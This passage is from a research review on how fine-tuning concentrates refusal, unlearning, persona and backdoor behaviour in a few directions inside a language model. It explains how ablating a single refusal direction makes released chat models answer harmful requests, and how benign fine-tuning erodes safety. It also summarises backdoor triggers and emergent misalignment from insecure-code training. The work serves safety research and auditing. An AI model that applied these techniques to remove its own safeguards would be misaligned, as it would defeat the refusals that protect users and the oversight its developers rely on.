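# Shared low-dimensional structure in the fine-tuning of language models: refusal, unlearning, personas and backdoors

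## What fine-tuning changes, and how shared structure is measured

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training after that. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, forget a subject or keep to a character, and anyone with a copy of the model can use further fine-tuning to undo those changes. Researchers who compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning often report that a large change in behaviour depends on only a handful of the several thousand directions in the model's internal space. Some also report that separate fine-tunes use the same handful of directions.

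Both findings bear on safety. If a safeguard depends on one direction, removing that direction removes the safeguard. An auditor also knows where to look if unwanted changes always occur along the same directions. How far either finding holds depends on the definitions of "few" and "the same", and each term needs a measurement and a baseline.

### Activations, weights and updates

A transformer, the design behind almost every current language model, turns each token into a list of numbers and sends that list through a stack of layers. The list that the model holds at one layer for one token is an activation. Its length, d, stays the same from layer to layer: in Qwen2.5-14B, a model whose weights anyone can download, d is 5,120 and there are 48 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's activation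 by itself. Neither part overwrites what it reads. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. The sum explains why so much of this research deals in directions. Whatever vector one layer adds stays in the total for later layers to read, and a researcher can add or subtract a vector by the same arithmetic.

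The weights are the numbers in the matrices that attention and the MLP use. Unlike activations, which differ with every prompt, the weights change only during training. The weight update ΔW is a matrix's values after fine-tuning minus its starting values W.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The training signal can be a set of example answers or, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe, human preferences: developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then optimise the language model against its scores. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is cheaper. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

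ΔW = (α/r) · B · A.

Here r is a rank that the developer picks in advance, and α is a fixed scaling factor. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the number of trainable parameters as r × (d_in + d_out). A rank-32 update to a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix therefore has 327,680 trainable parameters, compared with 26.2 million in full fine-tuning. *Beyond Higher Rank* (2025) explains that the product BA cannot have a rank above r, so the low rank of a LoRA update follows from the developer's choice of r and is not an empirical result, whereas full fine-tuning does not fix a maximum rank in advance.

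### The behaviours in question

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge or a capability, such as hazardous biology, from a finished model. Persona training gives a model a character or trait, and persona steering aims for the same result by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. A backdoor is trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Barez and colleagues recount a well-known example in which the model behaves normally when the year is 2023 and switches to a hidden dangerous policy when it is 2024.

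Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, even though those examples do not demonstrate the broader behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues framed the same code as material for a security course, the effect mostly disappeared. The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with two methods and measured 3.4% misaligned answers with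 low-rank LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Much of this literature uses LoRA, so its results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

### Directions, subspaces and rank

A direction is a vector v of length 1 in activation space, and the dot product h·v measures how far an activation h points along it. The most common way to find a direction is to take the average activation over prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtract the average over matched prompts that do not. This is called a difference in means. The refusal direction, for example, is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and researchers have used it to switch refusal off and on.

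A subspace contains every combination of a small set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in the set. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) build a subspace from pairs of prompts, one eliciting a behaviour and one suppressing it. They subtract one prompt's activation from the other's in each pair, stack the differences into a matrix, and keep the two directions along which the differences vary most.

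The tool for that last step is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a size, the singular value, with the largest piece first. The input and output directions are the singular vectors. The same tool describes weight updates. Strictly, the rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero, but that count treats a tiny piece like a huge one. Stable rank weighs them by size: it is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 10, 3 and 1 has rank 3, and its stable rank is

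(100 + 9 + 1) / 100 = 1.10,

because the first piece alone holds 91% of the total.

How concentrated a fine-tuning update looks depends heavily on the measure used. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned all the weights of a small Qwen model on 10,000 instruction examples and found that 97% of the update's singular values were above 1% of the largest. For a matrix of pure noise the figure is 99.6%, so this measure barely distinguishes the update from noise. Stable rank, computed from the same singular values, was about 10% of its maximum for the update and 43.6% for noise, a 4.5-fold difference. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions (the top one holds 4.2% of the squared size, against 0.6% in noise) and a long tail of weaker ones that together hold most of the squared size. For full fine-tuning, then, "low-dimensional"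 usually means that a few directions are much stronger than the rest, not that they contain the whole change.

The noise value helps in interpreting a reported stable rank. For a random m by n matrix, it is close to mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the full rank if the matrix is square. A stable rank of 100 in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix is therefore well below the noise value of about 250. Such a result is not unusual, because the pretrained weights are also well below the noise value before any fine-tuning.

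### Overlap and its chance level

Two subspaces can be compared by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between two directions that are perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspaces, until one subspace has no directions left. The subspace overlap is the average of the squared cosines of these angles, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. If the columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two k-dimensional subspaces, the overlap is ‖AᵀB‖²/k, which is the sum of the squared dot products between every column of A and every column of B, divided by k.

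For example, in three-dimensional space with perpendicular axes e1, e2 and e3, one plane might contain e1 and e2, and another e1 and (e2 + e3)/√2. Both planes contain e1, so the first angle between them is 0° and its squared cosine is 1. The second angle, between e2 and (e2 + e3)/√2, is 45°, and its squared cosine is 0.5. The overlap is the average of the two squared cosines, 0.75.

That is not a large overlap in three dimensions, where any two planes share at least a line and two random planes overlap by 0.67 on average. In general, two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. This is because the squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so each of the d squared coordinates of a random unit vector averages 1/d. The overlap with a k-dimensional subspace is the sum of k of these, which averages k/d.

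By this rule, random subspaces of a language model's activation space barely overlap. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of Qwen2.5-14B's 5,120-dimensional space overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078. Sharma and colleagues confirmed the rule by drawing random two-dimensional subspaces in three models, which overlapped by 0.0005 to 0.0008. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives an angle of 88.7°, almost a right angle, between random low-rank subspaces in a space of roughly 4,000 dimensions.

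Large subspaces can overlap substantially by chance. When the dimensions p and q differ, the chance overlap is the larger of the two divided by d. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the subspaces that an interpretability tool finds when researchers train it repeatedly on the same model. In GPT-2 the overlap is 0.683, but the subspaces fill more than half of the whole space, so chance alone would give 0.592. The overlap in Pythia-6.9B is only 0.274, but it is much stronger evidence of agreement because chance would give just 0.029.

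An overlap can also be far above chance and still leave two subspaces mostly different. Nadaf compared an eight-dimensional subspace for persona with one for writing style and found an overlap of 0.182. That is more than a hundred times the chance level of 0.0016, so the two are certainly related, but about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. Papers in this area do not always report both the overlap and the chance level.

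Another difficulty with k/d is that a few directions carry much of the variation in activations whatever the prompt, while k/d assumes an even spread. Two unrelated vectors can therefore look alike just because both have large components in those directions. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. The cosine between their misalignment directions for bad financial advice and for reckless sports advice then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf addressed a related problem by running the same analysis on random LoRA updates matched to the real ones. This gave a baseline of 0.11, compared with the textbook value of 0.014 for random directions. The measured similarity of 0.90 is far above both, but a result of 0.10 would have been well above the textbook value and still no higher than the baseline from random updates.

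### Three claims about shared structure

Papers on this subject often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

Compactness is the claim that one behaviour uses few directions across many prompts. For example, a model might use the same direction to refuse a request for a weapon design and a request for stolen card numbers. Convergence is the claim that different training sets that produce the same behaviour do so through the same directions. For example, training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code both make a model broadly misaligned, and convergence would mean that both use the same directions to do so. Cross-behaviour sharing is the claim that different behaviours, such as refusal and flattery, share directions.

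Compactness does not imply convergence, and convergence does not imply cross-behaviour sharing. Two training sets might each produce a compact change, but at right angles to each other. A model's refusals might all depend on one direction that is unrelated to its flattery. Compactness matters because it makes a single safeguard easier to remove. Convergence would let an auditor who has studied one harmful fine-tune recognise another made from data the auditor has never seen. Cross-behaviour sharing would worry developers who want to adjust one trait at a time, because changing it would disturb others.

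Some studies are hard to classify. Sharma and colleagues describe interactions between behaviours, but the "behaviours" in their main experiment are five categories of refused request, including copyright violations, sexual content and scams. Overlap among these categories is arguably evidence for the compactness of a single behaviour, refusal. The following sections group their evidence by these three claims, and classify a study by its design where its wording claims more than the design can support.

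### From prediction to cause

So far everything has been geometry. A direction may track a behaviour closely and still do nothing to produce it.

The standard tool for tracking is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but Barez and colleagues give several reasons why this does not show that the model uses it. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property, or later layers may never read that part of the activation. A probe for the 2023/2024 backdoor, built from simple yes-or-no prompts about doing something dangerous, told triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. That is enough for monitoring, but a claim about how the behaviour works also needs evidence that the model uses the information.

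Recent measurements show that a direction that predicts a concept well can be a poor one for changing behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares 14 directions for each concept, ranging from the difference in means to an ordinary probe. The probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, and adding it to the activations had a correspondingly weak effect on behaviour. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) confined probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. Median accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median gain in control over the model's behaviour ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. Much of what the unconstrained probes had learned was predictive but had no causal effect. No method of finding a direction is reliable in every case. *How Language Models Choose Sides*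 (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions a Llama model obeys. It reports that the direction that best separated the cases was not the best one to add, and that an average of four separate probes did give control.

To get at causes, researchers intervene on the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

For a subspace with basis B it is h′ = h − BBᵀh. Steering adds a fixed vector, with a number α to set the strength:

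h′ = h + αv.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4) and steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). Some studies use a variant of ablation that sets the component along v to its average value instead of zero. One example is *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that governs which language a model writes in.

A necessity test removes the direction and checks whether the behaviour disappears, while a sufficiency test adds it where it was missing and checks whether the behaviour appears. Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other. A necessary direction can fail the sufficiency test because the behaviour also needs other things. A sufficient direction can fail the necessity test because the model has a second route to the same behaviour, in which case ablation will seem to do nothing. Results are also often partial. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated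 the misalignment direction of a model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from about 21% to about 10%, so the direction accounted for roughly half of the effect.

The result of ablating a direction can also depend on when it is done. Ablation in a finished model tests whether the direction is necessary for the model to show the behaviour, while ablation throughout fine-tuning tests whether it is necessary for the model to learn the behaviour.

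These tests need random controls because any disturbance to a network's activations will change its output somehow. The control for steering is a random vector of the same length, and the control for ablation is a random subspace of the same dimension. If the random version has the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the chosen direction or subspace. In the Drake and Eberstadt experiment, random ablation left the rate near 22%. Sharma and colleagues found that removing the subspaces they had extracted changed their models' preference between refusing and complying 147 to 319 times as much as removing random two-dimensional subspaces.

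Ratios that large warrant some caution, though, because a random subspace is a weak control. It contains almost none of the activation (about 2 parts in 4,000, by the k/d rule), so removing it barely affects the model. An extracted subspace may contain a substantial share, so part of the difference could come from removing more of the activation. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation in his own experiment, whose control matched the dimension and the layers but not the share of the activation removed. A stricter control uses a meaningful direction unrelated to the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt tested one for steering by injecting a sentiment direction of the same length as their misalignment direction, and it did not increase misaligned answers.

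Steering experiments should also check that the model still writes sensible text. In one setting of *How Language Models Choose Sides*, 98.3% of the steered model's outputs were repetition loops, but an automatic checker still gave it a score of 0.276 for following the intended instruction. Studies of emergent misalignment guard against this by counting an answer as misaligned only if a judge model also rates it as coherent.

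## Theory: why training would concentrate in a few directions

Research into how few directions fine-tuning needs began with a more general question: how many adjustable numbers does a neural network need in order to learn a task? Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, answered it by confining training to a random subspace of the weights. Put all D weights of a network into one long vector θ. Ordinary training can move θ anywhere. Li and colleagues fixed a starting point θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and trained only the d numbers in z:

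θ = θ₀ + Pz.

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" (Li et al., 2018) restricted training to a random d-dimensional subspace of the network's weights and raised d until the network reached 90% of its normal performance. It called that value of d the intrinsic dimension of the task. For a network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits, the intrinsic dimension was about 750.

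Their toy example shows why so few dimensions can be enough. It has 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100, and each group must add up to a given total. These ten constraints leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions, so a random 10-dimensional slice through the space will almost surely contain a solution.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of full fine-tuning performance at recognising paraphrases. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. Aghajanyan et al. also pretrained a model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of the tasks it was later fine-tuned on kept falling as pretraining continued.

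### What a small random subspace implies

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. A low value such as 207 therefore means that solutions are plentiful. It does not measure how many directions fine-tuning uses or identify any of them, because the subspace was random and another would have done about as well. By the k/d rule, two random 207-dimensional subspaces of RoBERTa-Large's weight space overlap by about 0.0000006. Two developers could fine-tune the model for the same task in two such subspaces, both succeed, and end up with almost perpendicular weight updates.

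Subspaces are evidence of shared directions only if they outperform random ones. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on eight language tasks and extracted the main directions in which the weights moved during each run. They then retrained the model's main layers from the starting weights within those directions alone, mostly with 32 numbers per layer. The average score was 84.4, compared with 85.4 for full fine-tuning and 71.1 for random subspaces of the same size. Some of the advantage over random subspaces is built in, since each extracted subspace contains the route to a known solution. In a fairer test, they retrained on each task using only directions from the other seven. The average score was 75.6, compared with 60.0 for a random eight-dimensional subspace, and adding the task's own direction raised it to 85.8. The tasks evidently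 share some directions, but each also depends on directions specific to it.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning*, found a similar pattern when they trained vectors placed before the prompt instead of the model's weights. By adjusting only 250 numbers in a space learned from 100 tasks, they recovered 83% of the performance of ordinary prompt tuning on 20 new tasks. Their map from the 250 numbers to the vectors is nonlinear, so the space is not strictly a subspace.

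How many numbers must be trained also depends on the training signal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems by training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training the same 13 numbers on worked examples reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked examples make the model learn many details irrelevant to the task, while a reward carries little information beyond whether the answer was right. They built their subspace from the leading singular vectors of the model's own weights, so it wasn't purely random.

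Gradients concentrated in a few directions are weak evidence that learning takes place in those directions, unless someone also measures what the training steps change. A gradient is the direction in which the loss, the quantity that training reduces, rises fastest, and gradient descent steps the opposite way. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that gradients in image classifiers soon fall mostly within the few directions where the loss curves most sharply, about as many as there are classes. But in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), small image classifiers stopped improving when training could use only those directions, and learned as usual when it could use only the others.

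### Repeated openings and the gradient

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) attributes the compactness of refusal to the many refusals in the training data that start with the same words.

The derivation starts at the last layer, where the model turns the activation h into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The score of token k is u_k·h + b_k, where u_k is that token's output vector and b_k is a constant. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities p_k. Suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal whose first token is r. The loss on that token is

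−log p_r = −(u_r·h + b_r) + log Σ_k exp(u_k·h + b_k).

Differentiating with respect to h gives the gradient

g = −u_r + Σ_k p_k u_k.

Gradient descent pushes the activation in the direction opposite to g, towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

If every refusal in the training set starts with "I", then −u_r is the same in every gradient. The other term varies from prompt to prompt, but unless it cancels −u_r, the gradients point in roughly the same direction. If some refusals start with "Sorry" and others with "Unfortunately", the two groups pull activations towards different output vectors.

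To measure this, Labunets stacks the gradients of N examples into a matrix,

G = (P − E)Uᵀ,

where the columns of U are the output vectors, P holds the model's predicted probabilities (it is no longer the random matrix above), and E records the first tokens. Each row of E has a 1 in the column for that refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. Two columns of E never have a 1 in the same row, so they are perpendicular. The length of a column is the square root of the number of refusals that start with its token, and these lengths are the singular values of E. Their squares add up to N, and the largest square is the count of the most common opening, c_max. Therefore

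stable rank of E = N / c_max = 1 / (frequency of the most common opening).

If 60 of 80 refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 80/60 = 1.33, even if the other 20 all start differently and the ordinary rank is 21. If the 80 refusals instead use sixteen openings five times each, the stable rank is 80/5 = 16. The stable rank depends on the share of refusals that use the most common opening, so adding a few rare phrasings to a dataset barely changes it.

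The lemma is exact, but it applies only to E, which is several steps away from a refusal direction in the middle of the model. P and U can blur the pattern, and earlier layers transform the gradient as it passes back through them. Labunets proves that one layer can change the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio between the most and the least that the layer stretches any vector. The proof assumes that the layer acts in the same way on every prompt, which is not true of real transformer layers. Even under that assumption, the bound soon becomes too loose to use. With κ = 2, eight layers could multiply or divide the stable rank by 65,536, so the evidence for a link to the middle layers has to come from measurement.

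Labunets also considers only the first token of each refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives some support for that choice. It proves that, under certain conditions, the gradient of safety training stays concentrated on the first few tokens over many steps, so predictions for later tokens remain close to the original model's.

### Labunets's tests on OLMo-2

Labunets ran the tests on OLMo-2 1B Instruct, a 16-layer model with activations of length 2,048. The Allen Institute for AI, which made the model, has also released versions from earlier stages of its training. The base model, before any instruction training, rarely refused, and ablating the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests had almost no effect. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning. This is consistent with the direction coming from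 refusal training, but the released versions differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

Training adjusts weights, so a gradient with respect to an activation is not itself a change that training makes. In the central test, Labunets took one very small training step on a single example, recorded how the activation changed, restored the weights, and repeated this for the next example. If refusal training created the refusal direction, these changes should resemble the refusal residuals, which are the activation on each harmful request minus the average activation on harmless requests.

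The two sets matched in some respects. Both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, with 60 prompts in each dataset. A training step on a refusal moved activations at layer 7 along the refusal direction, while steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The subspaces matched only partly. At the last layer, movements from refusals overlapped the refusal subspace more than movements from the two controls did, in every dataset. At layer 7, which is among the layers where ablation works best, the overlap was lower and depended more on the dataset than on whether the model was learning a refusal. The main axis of movement there had a cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction on average, which is far above chance but means that only about 31% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

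There is also a circularity problem, because Labunets measured these training steps in a model that already refuses. A step that makes a refusal more likely may use the existing refusal direction, whatever first produced it. A stronger test would repeat the measurement on the base model and check whether the movements predict the direction that appears later.

The experiments that vary the refusals' openings are better evidence of cause. In one, Labunets kept the model and 80 harmful prompts fixed, and assigned refusals from a pool of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the gradients rose overall with the number of openings, and was on average 2.27 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15. In another, Labunets selected groups of real prompts whose refusals had more or less varied openings. Groups with more varied openings had residuals of higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction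 reduced their refusals slightly less. But these groups contained different prompts, so their topics varied as well as their openings.

Fine-tuning avoids that problem. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions and trained the model to refuse them, in separate runs that divided the refusals as evenly as possible among 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings. By the lemma, the highest possible stable ranks of E are 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two are below 12 and 16 because 40 refusals do not divide evenly among that many openings. Some runs learn to refuse faster than others, so Labunets compared them at the earliest checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, rather than after equal numbers of steps. At these checkpoints, runs with more varied openings had a higher stable rank in the residuals and lost fewer refusals under ablation. In runs that Labunets followed step by step, ablation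 reduced the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with 8 openings and by at most 0.375 with 16.

This is decent evidence that repetitive openings help make refusal compact in this model. It is less clear how much varied openings would help defenders. Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test its removal, and ablated only one direction at a time. If varied openings spread refusal over three directions, removing all three might work as well as removing one did before. Labunets did not test that, nor did he test larger models, languages other than English or refusal training by reinforcement learning. Every fine-tuning run started from a model that had already learned to refuse, and none used a large mixed dataset of the kind developers train on.

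### Fisher information and benign fine-tuning

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from a safeguard concentrated in a few directions and ask why later training on harmless data damages it.

They describe a safety skill, such as refusing, by a distribution of prompts and ideal responses. The model's utility for the skill is the average log probability that it gives those responses. Springer and colleagues assume that the starting weights θ* are already optimal, in that the model's probabilities match the ideal distribution exactly. No small change can then improve the skill, and the utility lost after a small weight change Δ is

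loss of utility = ½ ΔᵀFΔ + terms of order ‖Δ‖³.

The Fisher information matrix F is the average of ssᵀ over prompts and responses, where s is the gradient of a response's log probability with respect to the weights. For a direction v in weight space, vᵀFv measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to a small step along v. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures this sensitivity along its eigenvector. The alignment-sensitive subspace M is spanned by the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. M lies in weight space, whereas Labunets's refusal subspace lies in activation space.

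If an update had nothing to do with safety, one might expect it to miss M almost entirely. A random update to n weights has on average only d/n of its squared length in M. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. Springer and colleagues propose that the update starts out nearly perpendicular to M and then curves into it. They call the required combination of conditions the Alignment Instability Condition:

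- Low-rank sensitivity: the top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to no more than a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: the gradient g of the new task has almost no component in M, so that ‖Π g‖ ≤ ε, where Π projects onto M.
- Curvature coupling: the gradient turns towards M as the weights move, so that ‖F^½ Π H g‖ ≥ γ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss.

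The rest follows from a Taylor expansion. If the weights follow the gradient continuously for a short time t, then

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³.

The term in t has almost no component in M, but the term in t² has one, so the distance moved into M grows like t². Utility loss grows with the square of that distance, which gives the loss a lower bound proportional to γ²t⁴. While the training time is still short, doubling it multiplies this bound by 16.

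A model with two weights, x and y, illustrates the mechanism. Changing x is harmless, but changing y adds a safety loss of ½λy². The new task's loss is −x − cxy. At the origin its gradient is (−1, 0), entirely along x, so a check at the start of training would show no threat to safety. But as x grows, the gradient gains a component along y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2, so the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8.

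### Testing the assumptions

The safety loss is exactly quadratic in this example but not in a real model, and the proof has a gap there. The total movement of the weights is proportional to t, most of it in harmless directions, so the terms left over from the quadratic approximation, which are of order ‖Δ‖³, are of order t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 compared with 0.0001 at t = 0.1). The fourth-power bound therefore needs a further assumption that keeps the leftover terms small, and Springer and colleagues do not state one.

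Another difficulty is that the initial gradient need only be nearly perpendicular to M. Its small component in M adds a term proportional to εt, which outweighs the t² term at the very start of training. If γ is 1 and the coefficient of the linear term is 0.01, the lower bound on movement into M is negative until t = 0.02. The theorem therefore applies at most to the period between when curvature begins to matter and when the expansion stops holding.

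The assumption of an optimal starting model is also strong. No released model gives ideal answers to every harmful request, so fine-tuning could improve safety. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues require only that utility fall at least as fast as the quadratic formula predicts, apart from cubic terms. This weaker assumption still rules out small changes that make the model safer. Another appendix lets M rotate during training, but the result then holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. The paper describes the loss of alignment as inevitable, but its argument shows this only under all these conditions.

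The argument depends mainly on curvature coupling, which is an assumption about the new task. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ for any dataset, because doing so requires too much compute for models of this size. They also did not plot utility against training time to check for a fourth-power relationship.

Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They estimated F for each weight matrix in two small models from 100 safe responses, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions, and found that its eigenvalues fell steeply. Some of this decline is guaranteed, because an F estimated from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. They reported no comparison with ordinary text, so the decline may not be specific to safety.

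They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The bad-advice datasets contain wrong or reckless guidance. "Alpaca, selected" consists of 100 ordinary-looking instruction examples that earlier researchers chose because training on them tends to damage safety.

| Training data | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B | Full, Qwen3-1.7B | Full, Llama-3.2-3B |
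|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.68 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.15 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Reckless financial advice | 3.94 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Wrong medical advice | 3.92 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 4.55 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.51 |

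Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. But LoRA training on summaries or on mathematics left the Llama model's score at 1.10, slightly below where it started. The same mathematics data raised the Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.63. The damage evidently depends heavily on the model and the training method.

The overlap score, the value of the quadratic formula for a finished weight update, was meant to predict the damage from geometry. In full fine-tuning, it separated the bad-advice and harmful datasets from the benign ones, but it failed to pick out the selected Alpaca examples, which did serious damage. With LoRA, the relation between score and damage was unclear. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so a dataset that moves the weights further scores higher even if its update points no more towards M. A high score doesn't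 show how the update entered M, since a direct push and a gradual curve can end in the same place.

### How the two accounts fit together

Labunets explains why a safeguard might occupy few directions, and considers the threat of someone removing one of them. Springer and colleagues assume the concentration and derive a different kind of fragility, which arises without anyone intending harm. They prove that if a layer's outputs and the error signals reaching it all lie in an r-dimensional subspace, then the Fisher matrix of a d by d weight matrix has rank at most r × d. With r = 3 and d = 2,048, the rank is at most 6,144 out of a possible 4.2 million or so. Labunets's gradients are error signals of this kind, so repetitive refusals might help to produce the low-rank sensitivity that Springer and colleagues assume. This link is still a conjecture, because a stable rank near 3 does not imply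 a rank of 3, and nobody has checked whether varied refusal openings spread out the Fisher matrix.

Both accounts are about compactness. Labunets's mechanism would also produce convergence between refusal datasets that share an opening phrase. It is unlikely to explain emergent misalignment, where the training examples are insecure code or bad advice rather than stock refusals. The misalignment direction that Drake and Eberstadt ablated suggests that training can at least partly concentrate a behaviour without a stock opening phrase.

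The clearest evidence against Labunets would be a model that learned from the beginning to refuse with balanced openings and still stopped refusing when a single direction was ablated. Later sections cover how widely single-direction ablation works in released models. If wording is the main cause, ablation's success should vary with how repetitive each developer's refusals are. If models with very different refusal styles are similarly vulnerable, that would point to another cause.

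Measuring the loss of utility over the first steps of harmless fine-tuning would test the theory of Springer and colleagues. On a plot with logarithmic axes, their mechanism predicts a slope of 4 once curvature dominates, whereas a gradient that points into M from the start gives a slope of 2. The measurement should use the log probability of safe responses, because the rate of harmful answers can jump even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly. A slope of 2 across many harmless datasets would mean that the updates were never close to perpendicular to M and that curvature is not needed to explain the damage. The theory would also be less plausible if defences that block only the initial sensitive directions kept working throughout long training runs.

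## Removing the refusal direction from finished models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removed one direction from the activations of 13 released chat models, and the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the same direction made them refuse harmless ones. Most later work on refusal starts from this result, which Labunets's theory tries to explain. Researchers have since confirmed that a single direction can switch refusal off, but they have also found that refusal involves several directions and that the "refusal direction" Arditi and colleagues removed may not represent what its name suggests.

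### The 2024 experiment

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. They computed the difference in means at every layer for every token of the template text that follows the user's instruction, and treated each result as a candidate direction. They chose the candidate whose ablation most reduced refusal on 32 further harmful instructions, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions and ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on those instructions. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from producing a word such as "I".

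The procedure picks the most effective candidate, so its success shows that at least one such direction exists, but not whether there are others. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to find the best direction.

For the necessity test, they ablated the direction at every layer and token while the models answered 100 new harmful instructions, in ten categories ranging from fraud to physical harm. They searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether its content was safe. In Llama-3 8B, answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and answers rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two scores differ partly because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, the altered Llama-3 70B offered to help when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth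 is flat, but then explained that the Earth is round.

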